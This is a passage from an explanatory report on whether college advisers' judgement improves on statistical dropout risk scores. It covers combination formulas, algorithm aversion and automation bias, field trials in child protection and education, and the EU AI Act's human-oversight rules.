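All these forecasters worked before colleges had today's early warning systems. The academic samples in the 2013 meta-analysis date from 1943 to 1972, and the NELS data end in 2000. The age of the equations probably matters less than it seems, because complex methods have improved little on regression in student data. The advisers' position has changed more, because they can now look up attendance and grades during the term. The 2025 Danish admissions study by Nielsen and colleagues does not test human judgment alone, because the current practice it used for comparison also relied on school grades.

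### When counsellors saw the forecast

Hardly any of these studies tested a joint forecast. Grove and Meehl criticized practitioners who said they used both methods, because anyone making a forecast about one person still has to choose how to combine the facts. Kuncel and colleagues suggested that experts could start from the formula's score, make limited adjustments and write down their reasons, but they offered this as a proposal for research to test.

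Melton had already tested something similar before 1954, by letting some counsellors see the equation's forecast. According to Pollock's extracts, counsellors who were poor forecasters became as accurate as the good ones when they could use the actuarial table. But forecasts made with knowledge of the equation's result tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, a difference of borderline significance. This is augmentation without complementarity, although the forecasters were graduate students who had met each freshman once. A weaker forecaster can still add accuracy if her errors differ enough from the model's, but these counsellors evidently added none.

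Even with a good joint forecast, someone would still have to decide whom to help. Sarbin's counsellors had to rate every student. A correlation, like the AUC, measures accuracy across the whole ranking, so it is a poor guide to how well an adviser would choose students for a limited number of places.

Successful help may also have distorted the comparison. If a counsellor rightly worried about a student and then helped that student succeed, the counsellor's forecast would be counted as wrong.

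## When an adviser's judgement improves on the score

Melton's counsellors added nothing to the equation's accuracy. A weaker forecaster can still improve on a stronger one, but only if she has relevant information that the other lacks and that information is given the right weight.

### How much a weaker forecast can add

Suppose a college has two forecasts for each student, one from its model and one from the adviser, both in standard units so that it can add them together. The model's forecast has a correlation of m with the outcome, the adviser's has a correlation of a, and the two forecasts have a correlation of c with each other. With the best possible weights, the squared correlation between the combined forecast and the outcome is

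R² = (m² + a² − 2·m·a·c)/(1 − c²)

The formula is easier to understand if we split the adviser's forecast in two. One part is c times the model's forecast, which anyone could have worked out from the score. The remainder is her departure from the score. It has a variance of 1 − c² and a covariance of a − m·c with the outcome. Since it is uncorrelated with the model's forecast, whatever it explains comes on top of what the model explains:

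R² = m² + (a − m·c)²/(1 − c²)

Multiplying this out gives the first formula. The second term is the adviser's contribution, and it is zero when a = m·c. That would happen if she copied the score and added random errors, because her deviations from the score would then be unrelated to which students leave.

If m = 0.50 and a = 0.35, which are close to the correlations for the men in Sarbin's study, the adviser adds nothing when c = 0.35/0.50 = 0.7.

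| Correlation between the forecasts (c) | Best-weighted combination | Adviser's share of the weight | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 37% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 24% | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.46 |

Even in the best case, the gain is modest. If forecasts and outcomes follow a bell curve, raising the correlation from 0.50 to 0.56 increases the share of student pairs ranked correctly from 67% to 69%. Above c = 0.7 the formula shows a gain again, but only by giving the adviser's forecast a negative weight. Of two students with the same score, the one she worried about more would then be predicted to do better.

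The last column shows the result if the college takes a simple average of the two forecasts. Their sum has a variance of 2(1 + c) and a covariance of m + a with the outcome, so its correlation with the outcome is (m + a)/√(2(1 + c)). With these values of m and a, the average beats the model alone only if c is below about 0.45. When c is 0.7, the average is clearly worse than the model alone, because half the weight goes to a forecast that adds only noise.

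Equal weights can work well when the two forecasts differ enough. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, a study of five business forecasting problems, found that combining model and manager always beat either alone. On average, the combination raised R² by 0.09 over the better of the two. The study's rule of thumb was half model and half manager. A college should test that rule on its own students before using it, which requires advisers to record their forecasts before they see the score.

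### Giving private information the right weight

No single weight on the score suits every student. An adviser who spoke to a student yesterday has more reason to depart from the score than one who has never met him. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) hypothesised that people ignore this difference and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which tests for private information in college advisers' actual decisions, cites Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong as showing that people often rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable.

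Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 20% of students leave, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that failing two courses triples the odds. An adviser who sees the two failed courses should put the odds at 3 to 4, or a 43% risk. The model uses the same grades and also gives 43%. If she takes the score as independent confirmation, she will triple the odds again and get 9 to 4, or 69%, although she has learned nothing new.

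Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this error mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the benefit of showing someone an algorithm's output is the value of the information that is new to her, minus the harm from using it badly. When little of the algorithm's information overlaps with hers, she benefits even if she uses it imperfectly. With moderate overlap, a weak algorithm makes her decisions worse, and only a much better one improves them. With heavy overlap, she should never see the output, and either she or the algorithm should decide alone.

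These results depend on the assumption that people fully ignore the overlap, and some advisers surely don't. Still, they suggest that a crude score built from grades and attendance could worsen the decisions of an adviser who already checks both. They also suggest that a less accurate model could help her more than the most accurate one if it draws on records she never sees, such as financial aid or log-ins.

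Radiologists made both kinds of mistake in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). They gave the AI's prediction too little weight and did not allow for its overlap with what they had seen themselves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

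### Who judges first, and who combines

The simplest arrangement is to show the adviser the score before she decides. This takes no extra time, and the score can prompt her to look something up. But it also tends to pull her forecast towards the model's, which raises c and leaves her less to add. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a similar result from research on crowds, where social influence made people's estimates less diverse and could make the group less accurate. This arrangement also leaves no record of what she would have thought without the score, so the college cannot tell whether her private information improves the forecasts.

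If an adviser judges first and then sees the score, the college has a record of her own judgement, and she can notice where she and the model disagree. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment in which people who made their own prediction and could then update it did better than people who got no advice. Their initial predictions also showed signs of improving with practice. People responded more to advice when they got it less often, which is a reason to show advisers only the scores that might change their minds. Judging first takes time, however, and an adviser with 400 students cannot write down 400 forecasts every few weeks, though she might manage it for the 30 or 40 students nearest the threshold.

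In the third arrangement, the adviser gives her judgement and a formula combines it with the score. This avoids double counting and inconsistent weights, as long as the college has enough past forecasts and outcomes to estimate the weights. Soland's college-going model was a version of this, with teachers' ratings among its inputs.

The question the college asks the adviser also matters. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared asking people for a full forecast with asking only how much their private information should change the forecast. They proved that the narrower question gives more accurate results when people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers supported this. The advantage shrinks if people are erratic in judging the private information. A full forecast requires an adviser to weigh the grades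 again, which she does inconsistently and the model already does well. The narrower question would be something like "Given what you know that isn't in the records, how much would you raise or lower this student's risk?"

The college could also divide the cases between the score and the adviser. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) describes an ideal rule that uses whichever is more accurate on each case, but says that real decision-makers are unlikely to achieve this. A cruder division might be feasible. In the invented cohort of 1,000 students, suppose that both lists give 100 places to returning students and 50 to new ones. The score's list includes 90 leavers, of whom 65 are returning students and 25 are new. The adviser's includes 70, of whom 42 are returning and 28 are new. If the college uses the score for returning students and the adviser for new ones, whose records are nearly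 empty, it reaches 65 + 28 = 93 leavers, three more than with the score alone, and nobody has to weigh one forecast against another. This works only if the adviser is better for some group that the college can identify in advance.

### Experiments in other fields

Most of the evidence on how often people and AI together beat either alone comes from outside education. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

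The best predictor of whether combining a person with an AI helped or hurt was which of them was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks and got both results.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
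| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The type of task also mattered. Combining people with AI led to an average loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, it led to an average gain of 0.19, which could have been chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

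Deciding whether to call a student is a choice among fixed options, and models have usually forecast student outcomes at least as well as people have. On both counts, the review gives a college reason to expect its advisers to do worse than the score alone. However, results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. In the tasks in the table, the person and the algorithm judged the same reviews and pictures, whereas an adviser may have spoken to the student. Using the better of two imperfect measurements as the standard also tends to set it too high, so the average loss is probably slightly overstated.

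In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object that people in these experiments had little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the review and found that a typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers.

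The combination beat the better of the person or the AI alone by an estimated 0.12 when participants got that feedback and fell short by 0.17 when they did not, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies that also explained the AI's output, with an estimated gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain these results.

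Even if feedback helps, advisers get very little of it. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is late or noisy. An adviser may wait a year or more to find out whether a student left, and her own calls may have changed that outcome. A college could let advisers practise on former students whose outcomes it knows. That would teach them how reliable the score is, but not how useful their own conversations with students are, unless someone had kept notes of those conversations.

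Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on far fewer results than the first. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The update also excludes simple predictive models, which include most retention scores, so it is only indirect evidence about advisers.

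One difference in the newer results is that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. The newer result is exploratory, but it supports dividing the work, for instance by having the model rank the students and the adviser work out what is wrong and what to offer.

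### A field trial in child protection

The closest test of such a decision in real casework is a randomized trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They could investigate about 30% of the reports. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

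The model's AUC was 0.76, similar to that of the first-year college models. It mainly used the family's past contact with child protection, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves. The new allegation was not an input, so the workers had information about every case that the model lacked, and they knew the model lacked it. They noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

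Grimon and Mills measured the children's later hospital visits. An index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046), and injury-related visits were 21% lower (p = 0.068). Both results are close to the threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers had chosen the index's six components in advance but not how to combine them. Other evidence also suggests that access to the score helped, though. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not.

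With the tool, the teams seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or favour those with high scores. Among children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it. This suggests that the teams got better at overriding the score, though this difference too is uncertain (p = 0.07).

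The combination formula cannot describe this kind of gain, because it treats the two forecasts as fixed. Here the score apparently changed what the workers paid attention to. When they had access to it, they more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes and distinguished new events from old ones. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases.

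The trial shows augmentation, but it is less certain that it shows complementarity, because the law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by assuming that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone when the assumed effect of an investigation was realistic, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

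A score built from records advisers could already read might still help them by saving time and directing their attention. It can also help even if they don't follow it closely. The researchers suggest that it may be worth keeping some information out of the model so that staff retain an advantage over it. That is harder to accept for retention scores, because if the model can use attendance data better than advisers can, leaving the data out makes the score worse and gives advisers nothing new.

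The working conditions are much harder to reproduce. If five people discuss each case for ten minutes, a list of 150 students would take 125 hours of staff time. Advisers also can't open an investigation as child protection workers can, and students can ignore their calls.

Student advising differs from the Colorado cases most in when the private information arrives. Every Colorado case began with a fresh report from someone worried about the child. An adviser may have heard nothing from a flagged student for months, so she is often guessing when she overrides the score. She can find out more by calling him, but only after she has decided whom to call. For students like that, her judgement may help little in choosing whom to call but a good deal in deciding what to do once they answer.

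## Over-reliance, distrust and overrides

An adviser has to decide whether to call a flagged student even when she knows little about him, and she can go wrong by trusting the risk score too much or too little.

In the invented cohort, an adviser who follows the score's list of 150 exactly will call 60 students who would have stayed anyway and miss 110 who will leave. She can't avoid most of these mistakes, because she knows nothing that would correct them. A mistake is automation bias only if she had other evidence that the score was wrong and followed it anyway. For example, she might call a flagged student who told her last week that he had sorted out his fees, or fail to call an unflagged one who told her he was looking for a full-time job.

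She can also dismiss a correct flag or never look at the scores. If she ignores the system, she has only her own list, which includes 70 leavers instead of the score's 90. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a model that forecasts better than you do, typically after seeing it make a mistake.

In interviews and surveys, many advisers say they distrust the scores or don't use them, but these studies did not check whether the flags that advisers dismissed were correct. There is only indirect evidence, from laboratory experiments and studies of child protection, of how often advisers follow false flags or neglect students because the software did not flag them.

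### Advisers who don't use the scores

Jones (2018), in *Advising the whole student*, interviewed 14 professional advisers at an American public university, each responsible for about 300 students. Their software rated every student's risk of not graduating as low, moderate or high. None of them used the predictions strategically. They found it easier and more effective to read the transcript and talk to the student. They also doubted the data were current, and one said he was left "interpreting the interpretations".

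Most of them also had a moral objection. They feared that a prediction of failure could become self-fulfilling if the student or the adviser came to believe it. A more accurate model would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it. Some advisers said that an administrator had criticized them after receiving logs of how little they used the software. Such pressure may increase log-ins, but a log-in doesn't show that the score affected a decision.

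These advisers all worked at one university, and some had recommended others for interview, so their views may be unusually alike. *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising* (Klempin, Grant and Ramos, 2018) covered nine colleges and 58 staff who had expressed a clear opinion. Of the 26 advisers and other end users, 18 were wholly critical of the tools and two were wholly positive, both at colleges that had not started using them. None of the 12 administrators was wholly critical.

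The most common complaint was that scores clashed with what advisers knew about their students. One adviser described a student with a GPA of 3.9 whom the software rated high-risk, and another with about 2.1 whom it rated low-risk. Those scores may have been wrong, but students with excellent grades do leave, sometimes for lack of money and sometimes to transfer, which many models count as dropping out. The adviser did not know what went into the score, so he could not tell which explanation was right, and he concluded that the score "does not matter".

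All 17 people who doubted the predictions worked at colleges that were already using them. Staff may lose faith once they see the scores in practice, but Klempin and colleagues interviewed people at different colleges and did not follow the same people over time. The colleges that adopted early may instead have bought worse software.

Figures on use are scarce. Talamás-Carvajal, Ceballos and Hilliger (2025), in *The Facts Behind the Prophecy*, cite a 2023 study of course instructors, who are not advisers but receive similar predictions. Of those interviewed, 42% were actively using such tools, 20% had tried them and stopped, 18% had heard of them but never used them, and 19% had never heard of them. These figures don't show how often users override a tool for individual students, which would be more informative. However, a trial at eleven universities did log advisers' reasons for acting.

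### Losing faith after an error

Any adviser who uses risk scores will see them fail. In the cohort, 60 of the 150 flagged students stay without any help. If the adviser's calls persuade another 9 to stay, 69 flags will look like mistakes to her, including those for the 9 students who stayed because she called.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied how people react to a model's errors. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used application data to forecast how well real MBA students had done, measured by a combination of grades, classmates' respect and success at work. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

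The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, at one dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat their own forecasts. The other four experiments supported the same conclusion, with 2,367 participants across all five. In one of them, participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain the effect. The researchers attribute it to people losing confidence in a model more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

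These participants had less reason than an adviser to reject the model, because they had no private information about the students. They also had to accept or reject the model for all ten students, whereas an adviser can follow the score for one student and override it for the next.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more likely to choose a model's forecasts when they could change them. They asked 288 people, with an average age of 22, to forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and told everyone that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

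People used this freedom sparingly. Those who could change the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by 4.7 percentiles on average. The groups that could make changes forecast more accurately than the group that couldn't, because more of their members relied on the model, not because their changes improved its forecasts. In a later experiment, people were equally willing to use the model regardless of how much they could change its forecasts. In another, people allowed only limited changes made better forecasts over time than people allowed unlimited ones.

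A college could copy this by letting advisers move a student's risk score up or down by a few points. Only students near the threshold would then join or leave the list, and those are the students the model can separate with the least confidence. But an adviser who knows that a low-risk student has just lost his job would need to raise his score by much more than a few points, and the experiment could not measure this drawback of the limit.

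### Who follows the prediction

The opposite problem, trusting a prediction too much, may be more common among people new to advising. *LADA* (2019), a study from KU Leuven in Belgium, tested a dashboard of the same name with 26 people at two universities. The 14 experienced participants were six professional advisers at a European university and eight professors who advised students at a Latin American one. The other 12 were PhD students and undergraduates with no training as advisers.

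The dashboard helps an adviser plan a student's next semester. As the adviser adds courses, it finds past students with similar grades and course loads and shows the share who passed as one of five colours, from turquoise (80% or more) to red (less than 20%). It therefore predicts whether the student will pass the planned courses, not whether they will drop out. The participants made plans for real, anonymised students with few, some or many failed courses, using both the dashboard and their university's usual tools.

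At the European university, the researchers watched participants work and asked them to think aloud. The experienced advisers drafted a plan while reading the student's record and looked at the prediction only after choosing the courses. Most then tried other combinations to see how the prediction changed. At both universities, experienced advisers considered a median of two plans per student with the dashboard and one without it.

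The PhD students let the prediction guide them from the start. They added courses one at a time, checked the colour after each, and worked towards the highest chance of success. This is risky because leaving out a hard but compulsory course raises the chance of passing and may delay the degree. The experienced advisers instead aimed for enough credits to finish in three years.

Even so, the study doesn't show that the PhD students relied too much on the prediction, because it didn't measure whether anyone's plans were good. Melton's weaker counsellors became as accurate as the better ones when they could see the equation's forecast, so a beginner may be right to rely on a model. Doing so is a problem only when the model is wrong and the beginner could have known it.

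A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study that situation in real casework. Screeners at the county's child-abuse hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time the software showed them wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores the screeners saw with the correct ones. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't just ignoring it.

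This is encouraging, but the screeners could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. An adviser can make a similar comparison if she has just spoken to the student. Otherwise, she can't tell a wrong score from a right one.

### What an override has to achieve

Suppose an adviser starts with the score's list of 150 students and makes 60 overrides. She drops 30 flagged students, of whom 12 would leave, and adds 30 of the 850 unflagged students. Dropping 30 at random would remove about 18 who would leave, so she has some ability to spot false flags. But her additions must still include at least 12 students who would leave for her list to match the score's.

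Finding leavers among the 850 unflagged students is difficult, because only 110 of them, or 13%, would leave. If the adviser picks 30 at random, she will find about 4 leavers, and the joint list will contain 90 − 12 + 4 = 82 leavers. To break even, she has to find 12 among the 30, or 40%, about three times the rate in the pool. If she finds 15, the joint list will contain 93 leavers and meet the standard for complementarity.

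An adviser who can spot false flags but can't tell who else is likely to leave could drop her 30 names and replace them with the next 30 students in the score's ranking. If 9 of those would leave, the joint list contains 87 leavers, more than 82 but still fewer than with no overrides.

An adviser whose overrides lose a few leavers may still identify more of them than one who doesn't use the score. Even with random additions, the joint list contains 82 leavers, compared with 70 on the adviser's own list. If banning overrides would make advisers ignore the software, as the experiment with adjustable forecasts suggests it might, a college could reasonably accept some bad overrides.

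The break-even point is also lower if the goal is to keep students and not just to identify leavers. Suppose her calls would keep one in ten of the leavers she dropped but one in five of those she adds, because she picks students with problems she can fix. She then needs only 6 leavers among her additions to keep the same number of students.

One term's results are weak evidence of an adviser's skill. If she adds 30 students each term and an average of 40% of them leave, the number who leave will be between about 7 and 17 in 19 terms out of 20. She could therefore look hardly better than chance in one term and seem to have beaten the model easily in another.

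### Why student records cannot grade an override

A college might try to grade its advisers' overrides by checking at the end of the year who left. The 30 students the adviser dropped got no call, so the records correctly show how many would leave without one, which was 12. But she did call the 30 she added. Suppose 12 of those would have left without a call, and her calls kept 3 of them enrolled. The records will show 9 departures among the students she added and 12 among those she dropped. Her overrides will look like a mistake, although she added as many students who would have left as she dropped, and her calls kept three enrolled.

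When help works, the records always make an adviser's changes to the list of students to help look less accurate than they were. The records show every student she wrongly removed who then left, but the students she was most right to add stayed because they were helped, so they look like students who were never at risk.

Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2024) avoid part of this problem in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*. They randomise whether the decision-maker sees the algorithm's recommendation, and judge each decision by Y(0), the outcome without intervention. Comparing decisions made with and without the recommendation then requires only the outcomes of people who got no intervention.

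Suppose a college randomly forms two groups of 1,000 students, and advisers call 150 in each. The advisers have risk scores only for the second group. Among the 850 students they don't call in each group, 130 leave in the first and 110 in the second. Because the college formed the groups at random, about the same number of students in each would leave without help. The second group has 20 fewer of these students among those not called, so it must have about 20 more among those called. The college can work this out without knowing how many students in total, or which of the called students, would have left without help. It does have to assume that the scores affect uncalled students only by changing who gets a call.

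Comparing the joint list with the score's own list is harder, and the method usually gives a range. If the adviser made the 60 overrides described above, the two lists differ only in those students. Twelve of the dropped students left, and the score's list would have included them. Nobody can observe how many of the 30 added students would have left without a call. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 30, so the joint list contains between 12 fewer and 18 more leavers than the score's list.

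Assuming that a call never drives a student away narrows the range. The 9 added students who left despite being called would then have left anyway, so the joint list contains at worst 3 fewer leavers than the score's list. The range is also narrower when there are fewer overrides, because the two lists then have more students in common.

Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues applied their method to a randomized trial of a risk score for people awaiting trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing the score's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and decisions made by the algorithms alone would have been worse than the judge's. A judge can rule on each case separately, but an adviser with 150 places has to leave out one student when she calls another. If she saw scores for only half of her students, those scores would also affect which of the others she called. A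 college using this method should therefore randomize whole caseloads, so that each adviser sees either all of her students' scores or none.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Advisers often ask for explanations of predictions. Eight people interviewed by Klempin and colleagues said they didn't understand how the software calculated its predictions, and one professional adviser in the *LADA* study said he never trusted models because he couldn't understand them. Talamás-Carvajal and colleagues used Shapley values to explain the predictions of a dropout model trained on data from about 124,000 students in Mexico. Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs that raised or lowered it, such as earlier grades. The explanations matched the opinions and experience of mentors and tutors about 90% of the time.

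That makes the explanations plausible, but it doesn't show that they improve decisions. An explanation that fits what an adviser already believes could raise her confidence in a wrong score as easily as in a right one. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of experiments, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Even if detailed explanations don't help, showing an adviser which records went into a score might stop her from counting the same grades twice.

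Displaying a prediction's uncertainty has similar problems. The Leuven dashboard has a second coloured light that shows the quality of each prediction, based on how far past predictions were from the actual outcomes. The European advisers gave this display a median of 4 out of 5 for importance but 1.5 for its influence on their decisions. The Latin American advisers gave it medians of 5 and 4. The study collected these opinions but did not test whether anyone planned better with the display.

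In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of asking people to judge before seeing an AI's prediction. They asked 59 trainee teachers to predict the final grades of 25 pupils from eight facts about each, including earlier grades and absences. One randomly chosen group saw the AI's prediction before deciding. The other group made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

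Judging first did not significantly change overall accuracy. When the trainees and the AI disagreed, the average error was 0.82 for trainees who had judged first and 0.99 for those who had not, but this difference could be due to chance. Judging first also made the trainees less confident in their decisions. That may not be a drawback, since higher confidence was associated with larger errors in one of the study's analyses. However, advisers who dislike feeling less confident may stop using the tool.

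This was not a very favourable test of early judgement, because the trainees had never met the pupils and had no private information that judging early could have preserved. Both groups saw the AI's predictions, so the results can't show whether either group did better than the trainees or the AI would have done alone.

Fifteen of the people Klempin and colleagues interviewed wanted more training, and one adviser said he could see a student's risk factors on the dashboard but had no idea how to address them. The research organisation MDRC reported that advisers at three American colleges struggled with how to discuss risk data with students. These are good reasons to offer training, but neither study tested whether it improves decisions. Training that only explains the software, without the feedback that seemed to help in other fields, may achieve little.

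Letting people make limited changes to the model's forecasts is the best supported of these remedies. The evidence comes mostly from young adults in a laboratory, and it concerns people who would otherwise refuse to use the model.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

European law will require some institutions to guard against over-reliance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware that they may rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output (automation bias), and to disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires institutions that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

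It is unclear whether retention scores count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses in education covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes (including to steer a student's learning), assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. The list does not mention dropout prediction. A score that only prompts an adviser to offer help arguably falls outside the list, while one that steers students towards particular courses or majors comes much closer to being covered. The Danish admissions models would clearly be covered. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile individuals, as risk scores do.

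Among advisers, over-reliance, the problem the rule addresses, may be less common than distrust. The advisers Jones interviewed already knew they could disregard the score, and Article 14 does not require anyone to take a correct flag seriously. It also leaves it to the college to find out whether its advisers' overrides do more good than harm.

The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

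## Trials that gave risk scores to advisers and schools

A college can test whether risk scores keep more students enrolled by choosing some advisers or students at random, providing the scores only for them, and comparing how many students stay in each group. This avoids relying on records of individual overrides, which are hard to interpret. The result reflects everything that happens after a score is produced, including scores that nobody opens, good and bad overrides, and calls that achieve nothing.

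### Counsellors at a Dutch university

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to comparing advisers who have risk scores with advisers who don't. In this randomized field experiment, a large Dutch university used an early warning system to give its student counsellors risk information about individual students. The researchers estimated how counselling assisted by the system affected first-year dropout and academic performance.

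The system accurately predicted which students were at risk, but counselling with the system did not reduce dropout or improve academic performance. Plak and colleagues suggest that risk information may not be enough to solve the underlying problem of poor performance. Counsellors might also need feedback they can act on and recommended ways to counsel the students they identify.

The experiment therefore found no sign of augmentation, let alone complementarity. The extra information had no measurable effect on dropout, so it probably did little to distort the test of the forecasts. It would have distorted that test if it had helped more students stay enrolled.

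Trials are more informative when they measure academic performance as well as dropout, because small changes in a yes-or-no outcome like dropout are easy to miss. A trial with about 1,600 students in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 standard deviation improvement in grades, but would probably miss a two-percentage-point fall in dropout.

The counsellors may already have known who was struggling. They may have had no time to see more students, or no effective help to offer. A small benefit may also have gone undetected.

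### How many students a trial needs

Suppose that 80% of students stay without risk scores and 82% would stay if advisers had them. The number of students needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two retention rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With rates of 0.80 and 0.82, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3076/0.0004, or about 6,000 students per group. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 25,000 per group. A trial with 1,000 per group could reliably detect only a gain of nearly 5 points.

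Better targeting alone may produce a much smaller gain than that. In the invented cohort of 1,000 students, the adviser's own list of 150 includes 70 leavers. Suppose that seeing the scores raises this number to 100, which would be an excellent result. If her calls persuade one leaver in ten to stay, she keeps 10 students instead of 7, and retention rises from 80.7% to 81.0%. A trial would need about 270,000 students per group to detect that difference. If her calls persuaded half of the leavers, seeing the scores would raise retention by 1.5 points, and the trial would need about 9,300 students per group.

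A trial of ordinary size can therefore detect a benefit from scores only if the help students receive is powerful or if the scores do more than improve the list, for example by prompting advisers to contact more students. Researchers could calculate scores for everyone, show advisers the scores for only half the students, and compare only the flagged students in the two groups. This design would need fewer students, but it would miss any harm to unflagged students who no longer get a call.

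The trial must be even larger if it randomizes whole caseloads, which prevents scores for some students from affecting an adviser's other students. Students with the same adviser tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional student on a caseload adds less information. If 1% of the variation in retention lies between caseloads of 300, the required number of students rises by a factor of 1 + 299 × 0.01, or about 4. Detecting the two-point gain would then take about 24,000 students per group, or 80 advisers with scores and 80 without.

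### Training with and without a list in Guatemala

Few universities have that many advisers, but a national school system can run a trial on this scale. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) evaluated a programme for sixth-graders in 4,000 Guatemalan primary schools. About a third of Guatemalan pupils leave education between sixth and seventh grade, when they have to move to a secondary school.

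The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 schools to each of four groups. In the first, principals and sixth-grade teachers attended a half-day training session in 2018 and received a short guide. They learned how to explain to pupils the financial benefits of staying in school and how to help poor families apply for scholarships. The second group received the same training and a list of the school's pupils at high risk of dropping out. The third also received monthly reminders, and the fourth received nothing.

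In training, staff in all three programme groups were told to concentrate on pupils at risk, using their own judgement. Comparing the first two groups therefore shows what a list adds when staff already know what to do and would otherwise choose the pupils themselves.

Overall, the programme reduced dropout by 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. It cost US$2.91 per pupil, so each additional pupil who stayed in education cost about $220. The table shows the change in dropout, in percentage points, compared with schools that received nothing. Standard errors are in brackets.

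| What schools received | All pupils | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
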